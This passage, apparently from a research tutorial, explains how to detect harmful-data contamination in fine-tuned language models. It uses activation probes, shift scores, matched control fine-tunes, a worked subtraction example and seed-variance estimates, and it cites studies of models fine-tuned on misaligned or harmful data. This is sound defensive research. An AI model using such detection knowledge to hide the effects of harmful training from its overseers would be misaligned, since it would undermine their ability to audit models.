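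| | Zolfaghari | Parekh |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two fine-tuned models produced this activation? | Did this model move further from its starting point than a clean fine-tune did? |
| Measure | Trained probe, free to use any direction | Squared length of the filtered change |
| General effect of fine-tuning | Can raise the AUROC | Already included in the reference |
| Result with unrelated or benign data | 0.99–1.00 | About 0.5 |

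Parekh's value of 0.5 therefore means that the filtered change was about as large as in another benign fine-tune, not that benign fine-tuning left the activations unchanged.

It is less clear that the score responds specifically to harm. The legal persona differs from the medical advice in subject as well as harmfulness, and Parekh's main tests used medical prompts. Adding *correct* medical advice from a new source would have been a closer control. The standardised difference also barely grew, from 3.28 with 1% harmful data to 3.67 with 20%. If harmful examples caused the shift, twenty times as many should cause a noticeably larger one, and Parekh's own formula for the detection limit assumes that the shift grows in proportion. The contaminated training runs may have differed from the clean ones in some other way.

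The method was also less sensitive to the kind of training in the running example. With a rank-4 LoRA adapter, the AUROC for harmful data fell to between 0.82 and 0.86.

Neither study measured whether the gap between high-risk and low-risk prompts had changed. A probe can identify an adapter, and $S$ can be large, even when both classes have moved by the same vector, which leaves the gap unchanged.

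### Designing the control

To separate a change about risk from the general effect of fine-tuning, the researcher needs a second fine-tuned model as a control, and the same four averages for it. The control starts from the same checkpoint and has the same LoRA rank, learning rate, number of steps, chat format and typical reply length, so only the content of the training data differs. If the medical data contains no refusals, the control data shouldn't contain any either.

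The control data should also be about as narrow as the medical data. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little trace, so a general instruction dataset could understate the effect that any narrow fine-tuning has. Data about cooking or tax law would be a better choice.

Another control keeps the prompts the same and changes only the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 of its 13 fine-tuning datasets, pairing each model trained on misaligned answers with one trained on aligned answers to the same prompts. Its benchmark measures behaviour, but the design would work equally well for activations. In the running example, a cookery control would test whether medical text has a special effect, and a control with more cautious answers to the same medical questions would test whether the style of the answers has an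 effect.

Equal numbers of training steps don't guarantee equally large changes, since a model may have more to learn from one dataset than from the other. The researcher should therefore report how far each model's activations moved on neutral prompts, such as questions about the weather, measured at the same token and layer as on the risk prompts. If the control model's activations moved only half as far, it may understate the general effect of fine-tuning. The researcher could then scale the LoRA corrections to compare the two fine-tunes at settings where their activations have moved equally far. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that multiplying $\alpha$ by a number between 0 and 1 blends the fine-tuned model back towards its starting model.

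Neutral prompts also help explain a shift in scores. If the medical model's scores fell by 1.6 on low-risk medical questions and by 1.5 on questions about the weather, most of the fall was unrelated to medicine or risk.

### Subtracting the control's change

Let $D_F$ be the change in the gap between the classes after medical fine-tuning and $D_C$ the change after control fine-tuning, with all scores along the same direction. The part that might come from the medical content is

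$$E = D_F - D_C = (m_H^F - m_L^F) - (m_H^C - m_L^C)$$

The starting model's gap cancels out, but the researcher still needs it to see whether either model changed at all. Adding a control to the constructed example gives:

| | Starting model | Medical model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| Low-risk average | 0.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.75 |
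| Change in gap | – | −0.2 | −0.25 |

Here $E$ is −0.2 − (−0.25) = +0.05. The gap shrank slightly more in the control than in the medical model, so none of the loss can be attributed to the medical content. Averaged over the two classes, scores fell by 1.7 in the medical model and by 1.3 in the control, so most of the shift that made the old threshold useless was also a general effect of fine-tuning.

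The researcher should repeat the subtraction with d′, for both frozen and refitted readouts.

With only one training run of each kind, $E$ could be an accident of the random seed, which determines the initial values of $A$ and usually the order of the training data. The researcher can't know in advance how much the results will vary between runs, and published findings differ widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation that researchers usually report. In an extreme case, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2 three times on the same data, with 40% of the labels wrong; one run lost no accuracy, one lost 11%, and one collapsed completely. But Szablewski and colleagues saw little variation across three data orders, and in *Reference-Based Bias Detection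 in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a measure of bias in the activations had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds.

Suppose the researcher trains five medical models and five controls, and the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs of each kind. The standard error of the average $E$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{5} + \frac{0.08^2}{5}} \approx 0.05$$

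With an average of +0.05, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.17. The medical content could still have caused a small loss, but probably not one as large as 0.2. This interval covers only variation between training runs, with these 200 prompts held fixed, so the researcher still needs the bootstrap to account for the choice of prompts.

An $E$ near zero also doesn't show that the medical model is safe, because the control may have become less safe too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that training on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, substantially increased harmful replies in all three chat models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A control trained on Dolly might therefore lose as much of the gap as the medical model. The researcher would then be right not to blame the medical text, but anyone deploying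 the medical model would still have to deal with the loss.
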